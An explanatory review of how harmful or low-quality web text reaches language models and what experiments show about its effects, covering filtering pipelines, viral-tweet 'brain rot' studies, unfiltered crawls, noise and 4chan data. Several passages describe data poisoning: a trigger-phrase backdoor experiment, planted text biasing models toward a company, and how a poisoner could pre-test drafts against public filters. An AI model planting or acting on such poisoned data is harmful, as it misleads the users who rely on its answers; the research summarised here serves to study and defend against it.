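# Harmful and low-quality training data: its effects on later users of AI models, and data poisoning as a collective harm

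## How one person's text reaches another person's AI model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers train it on an enormous collection of existing text, adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) to improve its predictions. Most of that text comes from the public web, and the people who wrote it mostly meant it for other readers. The finished model answers questions for a great many people who never met those writers.

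The training text includes spam, abuse, falsehoods and text written by other models. People added a small amount of it deliberately to change what the model does. How much any of this hurts later users is an open question, and experiments have had mixed results. Some kinds of bad text do no visible harm to a model, while others make it worse roughly in proportion to their share of the training data. Models can also learn a few specific behaviours from a tiny number of documents. Most text on the web never gets into a model, so interpreting these results requires some knowledge of how text gets in.

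### Training a model and looking things up

Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model reads a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and is then adjusted slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Training lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gave it. The formula doesn't measure truth or decency, so a false sentence changes the model's weights just as a true one does. Only the rest of the training data, if anything, protects the model. Training on a thousand pages that contradict a claim works against it, but nothing works against a claim about something no other page mentions. That is one reason to expect the share of bad text to matter a lot for some harms and hardly at all for others.

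Developers can resume this kind of training later on new raw text, which is called continual pretraining. It costs far less than starting over.

A freshly pretrained model continues text and is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training then shapes how it answers. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes its training data along with its models. In post-training, the team fine-tuned the model on about 2.3 million sample answers, then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. For the larger of the two model sizes, pretraining and its follow-up stages took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Post-training sets are much smaller than pretraining sets, so a single bad example makes up a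 much larger fraction of the data.

Retrieval supplies text to a model without training it. When a user asks something, software searches the web or a private store of documents and adds what it finds to the model's input, which changes the answer but not the model's weights. Developers also add text to the input by hand. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, reproduces part of the standing instructions that the company Anthropic gives its model Claude Opus 5, including a notice about events later than the model's training data. The model has those facts only while the notice is in its input.

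### From web page to finished model

Suppose somebody posts a false claim about a medicine in the comments under a news article. Before the claim can affect any model through training, the page has to be visited by a crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically. Common Crawl, a nonprofit whose public archive of web pages is used in most large training sets, publishes a new crawl about once a month; the one for November 2026 holds 2.2 billion pages. Its crawler gives priority to sites close to the densely linked core of the web and usually takes only a sample of each site's pages, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Site owners can block the crawler with a small file called robots.txt, but the person who wrote the comment can't. Large developers also run their own crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot.

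Software then reduces the page to plain text, removing menus and layout code. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues simulated how planted text moves through such a pipeline. They found that comments usually remain because they are in the page's own code, but the content of automated advertising does not.

Now the discarding starts. Ettinger and colleagues give counts for each step of theirs, which began with 104 Common Crawl releases:

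| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Starting collection | 252.6 billion |
| Rule and language filters | 38.8 billion |
| Removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| Removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| Removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by topic and quality | 3.15 billion |

These crude rules block known spam and adult sites and drop pages that are too short, too long, too repetitive or too full of symbols. A language detector then keeps only English pages. Deduplication first removes exact copies of whole pages, then near-copies that differ only in a header or footer, then long strings of text that recur across the collection.

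The last step selects pages by estimated quality. The Olmo team trained a small classifier to separate ordinary web text from explanatory answers and chatbot conversations, and used it to score every remaining page. They sorted the pages into 24 topics and each topic into 20 quality tiers, then drew more heavily on the upper tiers. One example of their sampling scheme drops the bottom 40% of pages and includes each page in the top 5% seven times. The classifier scores how closely a page resembles helpful writing and cannot check facts, so it cannot be relied on to catch a fluent, well-organised falsehood.

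About 1.2% of the original documents reached the final mix. An ordinary page had better odds than that, because the early steps removed non-English text, obvious rubbish and tens of billions of duplicates whose text survived in another copy. Roughly a third of the distinct English pages that passed those steps went into training. The filters also mostly judge whole documents, so the comment about the medicine is more likely to pass because it appears below a respectable article. A text's inclusion probability is the chance that it ends up in a finished training set after being placed on the web. Graf and colleagues estimate this at about 0.13% for comments planted across crawled pages, most of which have no comment section.

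After the main run, the Olmo team trained the model on another 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of which other models had generated or rewritten, before post-training and release. The delay between a page's appearance and its effect on users varies. Olmo 3's web crawls stop at the end of 2024, almost a year before the release. Commercial developers move faster. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists crawled pages up to about May 2026 and gives 6 August as the date of its newest data of any kind. The model went on sale in the European Union on 3 September. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a knowledge cutoff of June for a model released on 1 September. Commercial developers publish no counts comparable to Olmo's, and Anthropic's description of its data cleaning consists of little more than the words "deduplication and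 classification".

### Other ways in

Public web text is the widest route. The EU's AI Act now requires developers to disclose the others too, in a published summary that covers public datasets, private datasets, scraped pages, user data and synthetic data (text that models generate), as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency* assessed 80 of these summaries and found vague and incomplete information.

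Chat logs and ratings are another route. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a Stanford analysis of six American developers' privacy policies, found that all six appear to train on users' chats by default. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists feedback buttons as one way that a chat may enter the training data for Claude Opus 5, so a user who rates a reply may contribute the chat as well as the rating.

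Text also passes from one model to another. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, so a mistake those models learned from a web page could in principle pass to GPT-6 Astra even if the page no longer existed. People's writing can also reach a model after another model has rewritten it. The Olmo team used one of OpenAI's models to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, then trained Olmo 3 on the questions. The people who wrote the original posts therefore contributed to Olmo 3 even if none of their sentences appeared in its training data.

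With retrieval, the false comment about the medicine could reach a user the same day if a search found it. It would affect only the answers for which the software fetched it, and deleting it would end the problem once search indexes were updated. But deleting the comment does not change models that have already learned from it in training.

Telling a chatbot that the moon landing was staged does not change what it tells anyone else unless the developer later trains the model on that conversation. The model's weights stay fixed while it answers, and it can refer back to earlier messages only because the software feeds them in again each time. Cursor, which makes a code editor, says most other developers train on fixed datasets and release a new model every few months. Cursor trains its own coding model on users' reactions and releases a new version about every five hours, but that model also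 changes only in a separate training step.

### What counts as degradation

People who say that bad data "degrades" a model may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the rest.

The most familiar is lower ability, meaning that the model solves fewer mathematics problems or writes worse code. Standard tests catch this fairly well.

A model can also acquire a tendency to state false or slanted claims as though they were true. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, using pairs such as Boeing and Airbus. To measure the resulting bias, which a mathematics test would not detect, they compared the probabilities the models gave to each name in otherwise identical sentences.

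Worse conduct means the model insults people, deceives them or helps with things it should refuse. An extremely capable model can still do all this, and more capability makes the conduct more dangerous.

Less variety is the easiest effect to miss, because each user may be satisfied even if a model offers everyone the same few plots for a short story. The loss shows up only when somebody compares many answers, or when the next model trains on them.

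Which users encounter the damage depends on its type. If a model's arithmetic gets worse, every user who needs arithmetic is exposed, and the developer will probably notice before release. Other damage appears only in response to particular inputs. In an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, researchers trained models on a small number of documents in which a chosen phrase came just before a stretch of random words. The models then produced gibberish whenever they were given that phrase and wrote normally otherwise. This kind of behaviour is called a backdoor, and the phrase that sets it off is the trigger. Average scores on ordinary questions would not reveal the backdoor, and almost no users would encounter it. Damage can also stay hidden without a secret phrase. For example, an error about one medicine is invisible to users who never ask about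 that medicine.

### Contamination and data poisoning

Contamination here means unwanted content in training data, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose. (Elsewhere in machine learning, it often means that test questions have leaked into the training set.) To create training data for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took real users' questions from a public collection of chats and had other companies' models write the answers. They then had to remove answers that mentioned other developers, along with reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. Nobody had planted this content, which came in with the borrowed text.

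Data poisoning is contamination that somebody places on purpose to change what a model does. The gibberish documents are a benign example. The same words have the same effect on a model's weights whether someone planted them deliberately or not. But someone who wants to poison a model can prepare the text beforehand by running publicly available filters on a draft, rewriting it until it passes, and choosing a subject that few other pages cover.

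### Questions for each case

Experiments on bad training data differ so much in design that their headline results are hard to compare. Five questions help.

1. What went into the training set? Clickbait, insults, machine-written articles and trigger phrases have little in common beyond being unwanted, and a result for one may tell us nothing about another.
2. How much of it was there, both as a share of all tokens and as a number of documents? A few hundred documents can be a negligible share of a large collection and still be enough to teach a model one odd response.
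3. Compared with what? If the bad text replaced good text, some of the loss may come from the missing good text. A fair control gets the same amount of training on clean material. And if the alternative is a strict filter, the comparison has to include whatever useful text the filter would have thrown away.
4. Which later users does the effect reach? It may be everyone, people who ask about one subject, or only those whose input contains a trigger.
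5. Does the effect survive post-training? Many experiments stop at the pretrained model, which few members of the public ever use. When Graf and colleagues went on to fine-tune their models on ordinary chat and safety examples, the smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference and one more than ten times its size kept less than 15%.

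## Training on viral social media posts

People write viral posts to amuse or provoke others, and such a post can be worthless as training text without being false or abusive. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether continual pretraining on such posts makes a model worse. "Brain rot" is slang for the mental dulling that people blame on too much trivial online content, and the team used it to mean a lasting decline in a model's abilities. They revised the paper in October 2026, changing some of its figures and adding the subtitle "A Pilot Study on Twitter/X".

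### Two definitions of junk

The team started from a public collection of tweets with counts of each tweet's likes, retweets, replies and quotes. They defined junk in two ways and ran a separate experiment for each.

Engagement junk, labeled M1, consists of short, popular tweets, each with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 reactions of all kinds. The control set consists of tweets with more than 100 tokens that nobody reacted to. Content plays no part in the selection.

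Low-quality junk, or M2, is defined by content alone. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled each tweet as junk (clickbait, conspiracy theories, spam, boasts about an enviable lifestyle) or as high quality (accurate, reasoned, informative). Three human annotators also labelled a sample, and their labels matched the model's 76% of the time. Longer tweets tended to get better labels, but popularity was almost unrelated to quality.

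Every set contains about 1.22 million tokens, because the team could find only that much long, ignored text. The junk and control versions of each model were therefore trained on the same amount of text. The team used four models that could already hold a conversation: Llama 3 8B from Meta, and Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B from Alibaba. (The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of weights.) The team trained each model on its tweets three times over, then gave it a round of instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on sample requests and answers, using 5,000 examples from the public Alpaca dataset.

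Instruction tuning needs to come before testing because training on raw tweets of any kind disrupts a model's instruction following. A test given straight after the tweets would mostly measure that disruption. Llama trained on pure engagement junk scored 30 out of 100 on a test of reading long texts before instruction tuning, and 72 afterwards.

### How scores changed with the share of junk

The reasoning test, ARC-Challenge, consists of multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren. The best-known result comes from a version in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in texts of about 4,000 tokens. In its CWE task, the model must identify the most common words in a long list. AdvBench is a set of harmful requests, and GPT-4o grades how far the model complies with them, so higher scores are worse.

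The team mixed junk and control tweets in different proportions to see how the damage grew. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

| Share of junk | ARC-Challenge, engagement junk | RULER-CWE, engagement junk | AdvBench risk, engagement junk | ARC-Challenge, low-quality junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tweets at all | 77.2 | 91.8 | 61.4 | 77.2 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 83.7 | 68.0 | 76.6 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 83.3 | 68.6 | 77.6 |
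| 50% | 69.3 | 61.8 | 89.0 | 77.3 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 62.7 | 90.6 | 77.6 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 52.3 | 88.8 | 67.7 |

When the share of engagement junk in the training data rose from zero to 100%, the model's score fell by 14.9 points on reasoning and 31.4 on the word-counting task. Xing and colleagues describe this as a dose response, meaning that more junk does more damage. That is right overall, but the first 20% had almost no effect. Low-quality junk caused no loss of reasoning even at 80% of the data, and lowered the score only at 100%. On these figures, a developer who included a modest share of such posts in an update would hardly notice the damage.

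Llama 3 8B was also the most sensitive of the four. Qwen3 4B, the newest, fell only from 90.3 to 86.4 on the same reasoning test and from 94.1 to 93.3 on RULER as a whole. Model size may not explain the difference. After training on pure engagement junk, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights lost 5 points on ARC-Challenge without written reasoning, about as much as the 8-billion version did. The team reported no control run at that size, so some of the loss may come from training on tweets of any kind.

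To summarise the four models together, the team used Hedges' g, a standard measure of effect size:

g = (1 − 3/(4N − 9)) × (control average − junk average) / s

Here N is the number of scores (eight, from four models in two conditions) and s is the typical spread of scores within a condition. The first factor shrinks the result slightly because the sample is small. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one. The team reports values above 0.3 for reasoning, long texts and safety after training on engagement junk.

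The effect size g is a poor guide to how much any one model lost, because the spread it divides by comes mostly from the gap between weak and strong models, which is unrelated to junk. On ARC-Challenge with written reasoning, the four control models score from 38 to 90, so an average loss of 7.5 points gives a g of only about 0.26. The direction of the change is more telling, since all four models did worse after engagement junk than after control tweets, both on that test and on RULER.

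### Safety and personality

Training on pure engagement junk made Llama much more likely to comply with harmful requests, as the table shows, but barely affected Qwen2.5 7B, whose risk score was 43.2 after control tweets and 44.4 after junk. Llama's risk score was about the same after low-quality junk (84.4) as after good tweets (83.8), and Qwen3 4B's was lower after low-quality junk (26.2) than after good tweets (33.8). The good tweets alone raised Llama's score by more than 20 points. Earlier researchers had found that further training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, and this seems to explain most of the safety loss in the low-quality experiment.

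The personality results drew attention because the team reported rises in "dark traits". They used TRAIT, a test in which the model chooses responses to everyday situations based on human personality questionnaires. Llama's psychopathy score was 2.2 originally, 39.7 after control tweets and 75.7 after pure engagement junk. None of the other three models scored above 12.2 after the same junk. Some changes were for the better. After low-quality junk, Llama scored higher on agreeableness than after good tweets (82.0 against 70.6) and slightly lower on narcissism.

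A questionnaire designed for people may not measure anything in a language model. Xing and colleagues reply that TRAIT tests decisions in concrete situations, whereas ordinary questionnaires rely on people's descriptions of themselves. But their own figures for Qwen3 4B are hard to take at face value. The model scored 21.5 for psychopathy and 53.1 for conscientiousness before training on any tweets, and 2.1 and 90.6 after training only on short viral tweets. Viral tweets are unlikely to have given the model better values. The training probably changed how it handles multiple-choice questions, which could also explain some of Llama's apparent decline. The safety results are better evidence of worse conduct, since there the model had to write replies to harmful requests.

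### Skipped reasoning and partial recovery

To find out why reasoning scores fell, the team had GPT-4o-mini sort Llama's wrong answers by type. After training on engagement junk, Llama got 501 of 1,172 questions wrong, and about three quarters of those answers contained no reasoning. Others lacked a plan or skipped planned steps. The team calls all three failures "thought-skipping", and together they accounted for 87% of the errors.

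A model trained on short, popular posts might simply have learned to be brief, and the scores partly support this. When Llama picked answers without writing any reasoning, engagement junk lowered its score by 4.6 points relative to the control, compared with 14.9 points when the team asked for reasoning. Much of the damage therefore seems to be a lost habit of working through problems. If so, it should be fairly easy to repair.

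The team tried several repairs on Llama, first giving it criticisms of its failed answers and asking it to try again. When Llama wrote the criticisms itself, it skipped less reasoning but made more errors overall. Criticisms from GPT-4o-mini worked much better, and after six rounds Llama skipped reasoning about as often as the original model. This doesn't show whether Llama still had the ability to reason fully on its own, because GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model, was also supplying facts and logic.

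Then they trained the damaged model further, using either 5,000 to 50,000 instruction-tuning examples or up to 2.4 million tokens of C4, a collection of cleaned web text. Instruction tuning helped more than clean text did, but neither fully restored the model's performance. The best repaired models scored 9 points below the original on RULER, having regained more than half of the loss. On ARC-Challenge with written reasoning, they remained 17.3 points below the original, having regained only about 3 of the 20 points lost.

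Xing and colleagues conclude that the model has "deeply internalized" the damage. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they measured the remaining gap against the original model, although training on the control tweets alone had lowered the score on the same reasoning test by 5 points. They also tried to repair the model with only 50,000 general-purpose examples, while the Olmo team used about 2.3 million in the first step of post-training alone. Nobody has reported retraining a junk-trained model on a comparable scale.

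### Popularity and length

Engagement junk is both short and popular, so the team also trained Llama on sets that they had selected by only one of these properties. The gaps between junk and control were:

| Test | Selected by length only | Selected by popularity only | Selected by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, written reasoning | −10.0 | −16.6 | −14.9 |
| RULER | −16.9 | −13.7 | −18.7 |
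| AdvBench risk | +28.6 | +6.4 | +20.8 |

According to the abstract, a post's popularity is a better indicator of brain rot than its length. This is true for reasoning, but length matters somewhat more than popularity for tasks with long texts, and far more for safety.

The model never sees how many likes a post received, so it is still surprising that the number predicts anything. Popular posts must differ in their wording. The team found that engagement junk was angrier, more insulting and much more negative than the control set, and that its writers talked about themselves more. Its vocabulary was no poorer, and it contained fewer duplicates. These differences might explain the effect, but the team acknowledges that it did not test any of them separately.

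### Other comparisons and real training

The long, ignored tweets in the control set are an odd standard, because no developer would choose them either. In the revised paper the team added two more comparisons, with the same amount of training on C4 and on tweets picked at random:

| Text used for further training | ARC-Challenge, written reasoning | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 93.9 | 61.4 |
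| Long, ignored tweets | 72.1 | 89.7 | 68.0 |
| C4 web text | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random tweets | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Short, popular tweets | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on ordinary web text (C4) alone lowered the model's reasoning score by more than 10 points. Compared with that, engagement junk lowered it by about 9 additional points rather than 15. The evidence against tweets is stronger for long texts, where C4 did little harm and even random tweets did a lot.

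The effect also depends on the learning rate, which controls how far each batch of text moves a model's weights. When the rate was ten times lower, the RULER gap between junk and control shrank from 18.7 points to 4.3. At ten times the original rate, even the control tweets badly damaged the model, lowering its RULER score to 40.3.

These experiments do not closely resemble how developers update their models. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes updates on 6 billion and 40 billion tokens of recent web text, filtered for educational value. The smaller update is nearly 5,000 times the size of the tweet sets and contains a much wider range of writing. Xing and colleagues accept that other text might dilute the junk when a developer pretrains a model from scratch, but they argue that an update may draw heavily on one new source, where dilution offers less protection.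 That is a fair warning to anyone planning to update a model on a social media feed, but it has little bearing on a few viral posts in a large and varied collection.

### Revisions and replication

The paper's wording has become more careful since 2025. The first version, *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!*, stated that "data quality is a causal driver of LLM capability decay". The team now writes that the social effects of data "could be" a causal driver of this decay in continual pretraining, and warns against extending the result to other platforms.

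They also tightened the engagement control set, which had originally included tweets with up to 500 reactions. The control model's reasoning score dropped from 74.9 to 72.1, which narrowed its gap with the model trained on junk. The control model was safer than before on AdvBench, and the gap there nearly doubled.

A third change corrected the dates of the tweets. The version of *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"!* submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR dated the collection to 2010, and The Decoder's *Junk data from X makes large language models lose reasoning skills* repeated the date. The revised paper gives 2021 to 2023, which fits the 2023 file dates of its source dataset, enryu43's *twitter100m_tweets*. The tweets are therefore more recent than early readers had reason to think, though they still predate the surge in machine-written posts.

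No independent group appears to have published a replication. One would require few resources, because the team has released its code, models and data, and each training set is only about as long as ten novels.

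## Training on unfiltered web text and toxic forums

The brain rot experiments further trained finished models on a small, concentrated set of bad posts. In pretraining, bad text is mixed in with everything else. Even so, developers discard most web text beforehand because they assume it would make the model worse. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested this assumption and concluded that "the best data filter is no data filter" when there is enough computing power.

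### Six versions of one crawl

The team drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from an archive of Common Crawl pages that predate 2023. They then applied five filters to it, all from one public filtering pipeline:

| Version | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 670 million |
| Pages with at least two common English words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Pages without heavy repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
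| Pages a classifier rates as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb (these three rules and others like them) | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 14 million |

Much of the text these filters remove isn't low-quality. The English filter alone drops 72% of the tokens, and a good part of that is presumably sound writing in other languages.

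The models had between 15 million and 7 billion weights. The team trained them for different lengths of time, repeating the text when it ran out, and compared the best result from each version regardless of how much training it took. Their main measure was loss, the average of −log p from the training formula, on text the models had not trained on. This text came from C4 and two other fairly clean collections, one of educational web pages and one of machine-written lessons, so the test did not favor the unfiltered version.

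A model with 15 million weights did worse when trained on the raw sample than on four of the five filtered versions, and the gap showed no sign of closing with longer training. Models with 330 million weights or more did worse with the raw sample at first, but by the end of training they did better with it than with any of the five filtered versions. This change happened earlier in training for larger models. A model with 1 billion weights trained on the raw sample had the lowest loss, 3.37. Scores on three question-answering tests were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

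### More text or better text

The strictest filter leaves little more than a hundred novels' worth of text, which a large model can quickly memorize. To make the comparison fairer, the team also tried 100 million tokens filtered in the same way. The raw sample again gave better results, but it was still nearly seven times as large.

*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared training on different mixtures of raw and strictly filtered web pages. With the amount of distinct text held constant, models with 80 million active weights performed better as the share of filtered text increased. But strict filtering shrinks the supply about fortyfold, and raw text used once gave better results than filtered text repeated 32 times. Raw text can therefore make up for being worse token for token by supplying more new material. The researchers expect a moderate filter to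 work better than either approach.

Running out of text can't be the whole explanation, though. The experiments in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) trained models on each text only once. Keeping only the top 3% of text worked best for small training budgets, but progressively looser filters overtook it as budgets grew, apparently because larger models learn more from mediocre text.

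### Random strings and scrambled words

Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of junk to the raw sample. One was random strings made from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters. The other was additional web pages with their words in random order.

Random strings and scrambled pages both hurt the smallest model. As models grew, the damage from random strings shrank towards zero, and scrambled pages began to help. After about 11 billion tokens of training, a model with 330 million weights did better with scrambled pages than without them, unless they outnumbered the ordinary text eight to one. Even at that ratio, its loss was still falling when training stopped.

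A scrambled page about France still has "Paris" and "France" near each other, so a model can learn that the two are connected. These pages were also added to the other training material, while the junk tweets in the brain rot experiments replaced other tweets.

Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, had already found a similar tolerance in GPT-2-sized models (124 million weights). When random tokens made up 20% of the training data, loss on clean text rose by only about 1%, and average accuracy on four text-classification tasks did not fall.

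### Why size matters

To explain the role of size, Mohri and colleagues use a deliberately simple mathematical model that must learn several tasks at once. Its rank, r, is the number of independent patterns it can store. The lowest error it can reach is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ᵨ + unavoidable noise

Each σ² is the error that storing one more pattern would remove, in order from largest to smallest, and ρ is the number of patterns in the data.

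Suppose a model is trained on two equally difficult tasks, continuing real sentences and continuing junk strings, which require unrelated patterns. If 80% of the examples are junk, σ² is 0.8 for the junk and 0.2 for the real sentences. A model with room for only one pattern reduces its average error most by learning the junk pattern. Its remaining error of 0.2 falls entirely on real sentences, which it cannot continue at all. Filtering out the junk would solve this problem. A model with room for two patterns learns both, so it would not benefit from filtering.

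Real language models are far more complicated than the theorem's setting, and the team offers the theorem as an explanation after the fact. The theorem also explains only how junk becomes harmless, so the gains from raw and scrambled pages must come from something useful in them.

### Text that is false rather than worthless

The argument works only if the model can distinguish the two tasks. Junk strings look nothing like real sentences, so a large enough model can handle them separately. But a page stating that the capital of France is Copenhagen begins exactly as a true page would, so no amount of extra capacity helps. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital if it trains on enough such pages.

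The scrambled pages caused a mild version of this problem. The model trained on scrambled text lost its advantage at the first word of a page, where no earlier text shows whether the page is scrambled.

In an appendix, the team treats a model's answer as a weighted vote among similar training passages. If a share P of those passages gives the right answer, a filter improves the loss by

−log(P + (1 − P) × w/c)

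where w is the fraction of wrong passages that the filter keeps and c is the fraction of right ones. Say that 90% of the passages are right, and a filter keeps half of those but only a tenth of the wrong ones. The right answer's share then rises to about 98%. A filter that judges only style will keep well-written true and false passages at the same rate, which makes w/c equal to 1 and the improvement zero. Quality classifiers like the Olmo team's come close to this. They are good at removing the kind of text that large models can learn to tolerate, and poor at removing the kind that capacity can't fix.

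How common are plain falsehoods on the web? The team made a small check, searching Common Crawl for keywords from exam questions in four subjects and asking GPT-5 mini whether each page supported or contradicted the correct answer. These are the average numbers of pages per question:

| Subject | Supporting | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
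| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Most of the pages did neither, but supporting pages outnumbered contradicting ones by at least twelve to one. This is somewhat reassuring. However, few people have a motive to spread lies about college biology, and the team chose subjects with rare keywords to make searching easier, so the result can't be carried over to vaccines, elections or a company's reputation. The average also doesn't show whether the only relevant page for some questions is wrong. And since the pages predate 2023, they contain little machine-written text.

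### The computing power needed

The larger the crawl, the more training it takes for raw text to outperform RefinedWeb. For a model with 1 billion weights, this took about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three passes over 2 billion tokens, and ten over 10 billion. For a model with 80 million weights, raw text outperformed RefinedWeb on the smallest sample but never on the largest.

Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to the whole archive of 240 trillion tokens. They project that training on raw Common Crawl would overtake training on RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest current training runs near 5 × 10²⁶, about 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ for 2030. In one of their two calculations, the model trains on the archive four times and would need roughly 170 trillion weights.

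The projection extends to 24,000 times as much text as the team ever trained on. It also covers only RefinedWeb, a fairly crude filter, and better filters may move the crossing point further away. *Unlocking Latent Value* (2026) applied a more precise filter to pages from tiers that developers often discard. Models trained on the remaining pages had 11 to 12% lower loss on programming tests than models trained on the unfiltered top tier. Mohri and colleagues themselves expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is limited, as it currently is everywhere.

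### Noise that ruins a training run

Larger models can be more vulnerable to some kinds of junk data. Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, inserted random tokens into clean documents and repeated each training run 20 times. Some runs on the noisy text diverged, meaning that the loss rose sharply and stayed high, but no run on clean text did. Noise drawn from only five different tokens was the most likely to cause divergence. Larger models diverged more often than smaller ones, especially if they had many layers. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion weights diverged in 15% of runs when 5% of its tokens were noise.

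This finding does not contradict the results for random strings, because those experiments used a much wider vocabulary and put the strings in separate documents. Zhang and colleagues also left out a common method of stabilising training, so other models may be more stable. A failed run costs the developer money, but it is hard to miss, so later users would never encounter the model.

The milder damage from noisy web text depends partly on how training begins. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) briefly trained a model with 1 billion weights on artificial sequences before training it on noisy web text. The model needed up to 49% less web text to reach the same loss as a model without this warm-up.

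### What loss does not measure

Low loss does not guarantee a useful model. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models on ever more strictly selected web pages. The models generally became more accurate on science questions but often became worse at predicting the high-quality text used as the standard for selection. This happened because a quality classifier favours pages unlike the ordinary web, while even a good collection contains plenty of text that resembles ordinary web pages. Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on loss, so they may have underestimated how much filters help with the tasks people care about.

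The experiments also didn't test whether the models trained on raw text were more abusive or more willing to help with something dangerous, and none of the models had post-training.

### Adding 4chan posts

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), Li, Chen and colleagues at Harvard pretrained models with about 1 billion weights on C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme and insulting content. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the training data, in steps of five percentage points. The amount of C4 stayed the same at about 20 billion tokens, so the more toxic mixtures had as much clean text as the others.

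General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was 31.2% without 4chan data, 32.8% with 20% and 31.4% with 25%. Guessing would score 25%, so these models are weak and the differences mean little.

The experiment was based on the idea that a model can control a concept more easily if it represents that concept clearly. A language model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap. Li and colleagues measured the entanglement of a concept i as the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j, where each v is a concept's unit vector. In a toy model with four dimensions and twelve concepts, a concept that was rare in the training data was heavily entangled with another, and adding more examples of it reduced the overlap. If toxicity is rare in a cleaned training set, its direction may overlap with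 those of harmless concepts, and pushing the model away from toxicity would damage those concepts too.

To see whether this carried over to the larger models, the team fed them thousands of statements that people had rated for toxicity and trained simple classifiers to recognise the toxic ones from the activity of each attention head. Attention heads are small units that combine information from different words. With 25% 4chan text in pretraining, average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher than without it. But more heads yielded highly accurate classifiers, and the next step used only the best heads.

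### Making the model less toxic

That step was steering. While the model writes, software shifts the activity of the 30 most accurate heads away from the toxic direction, leaving the weights unchanged. Li and colleagues compared this with a written instruction to be respectful, ordinary fine-tuning, and training on pairs of better and worse answers. An automatic service rated the models' output from 0 to 100 for toxicity on two sets of prompts, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts (RTP). Each cell gives the result for clean pretraining, followed by the result with 10% 4chan text:

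| Treatment | ToxiGen toxicity | RTP toxicity | Loss on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 49.5 | 31.2 / 46.1 | 2.60 / 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 / 29.1 | 31.0 / 24.8 | 2.62 / 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 16.3 | 24.8 / 20.1 | 2.63 / 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 / 8.2 | 20.4 / 14.3 | 2.72 / 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 2.6 | 13.3 / 7.1 | 2.88 / 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 / 37.6 | 28.0 / 25.8 | 2.68 / 2.71 |
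| Training on answer pairs | 38.9 / 27.5 | 29.7 / 13.0 | 2.71 / 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan was clearly more toxic than the model with clean pretraining before treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. With steering, the benefit peaked at about 10% 4chan text and shrank at higher proportions, though those models were still less toxic than the clean one.

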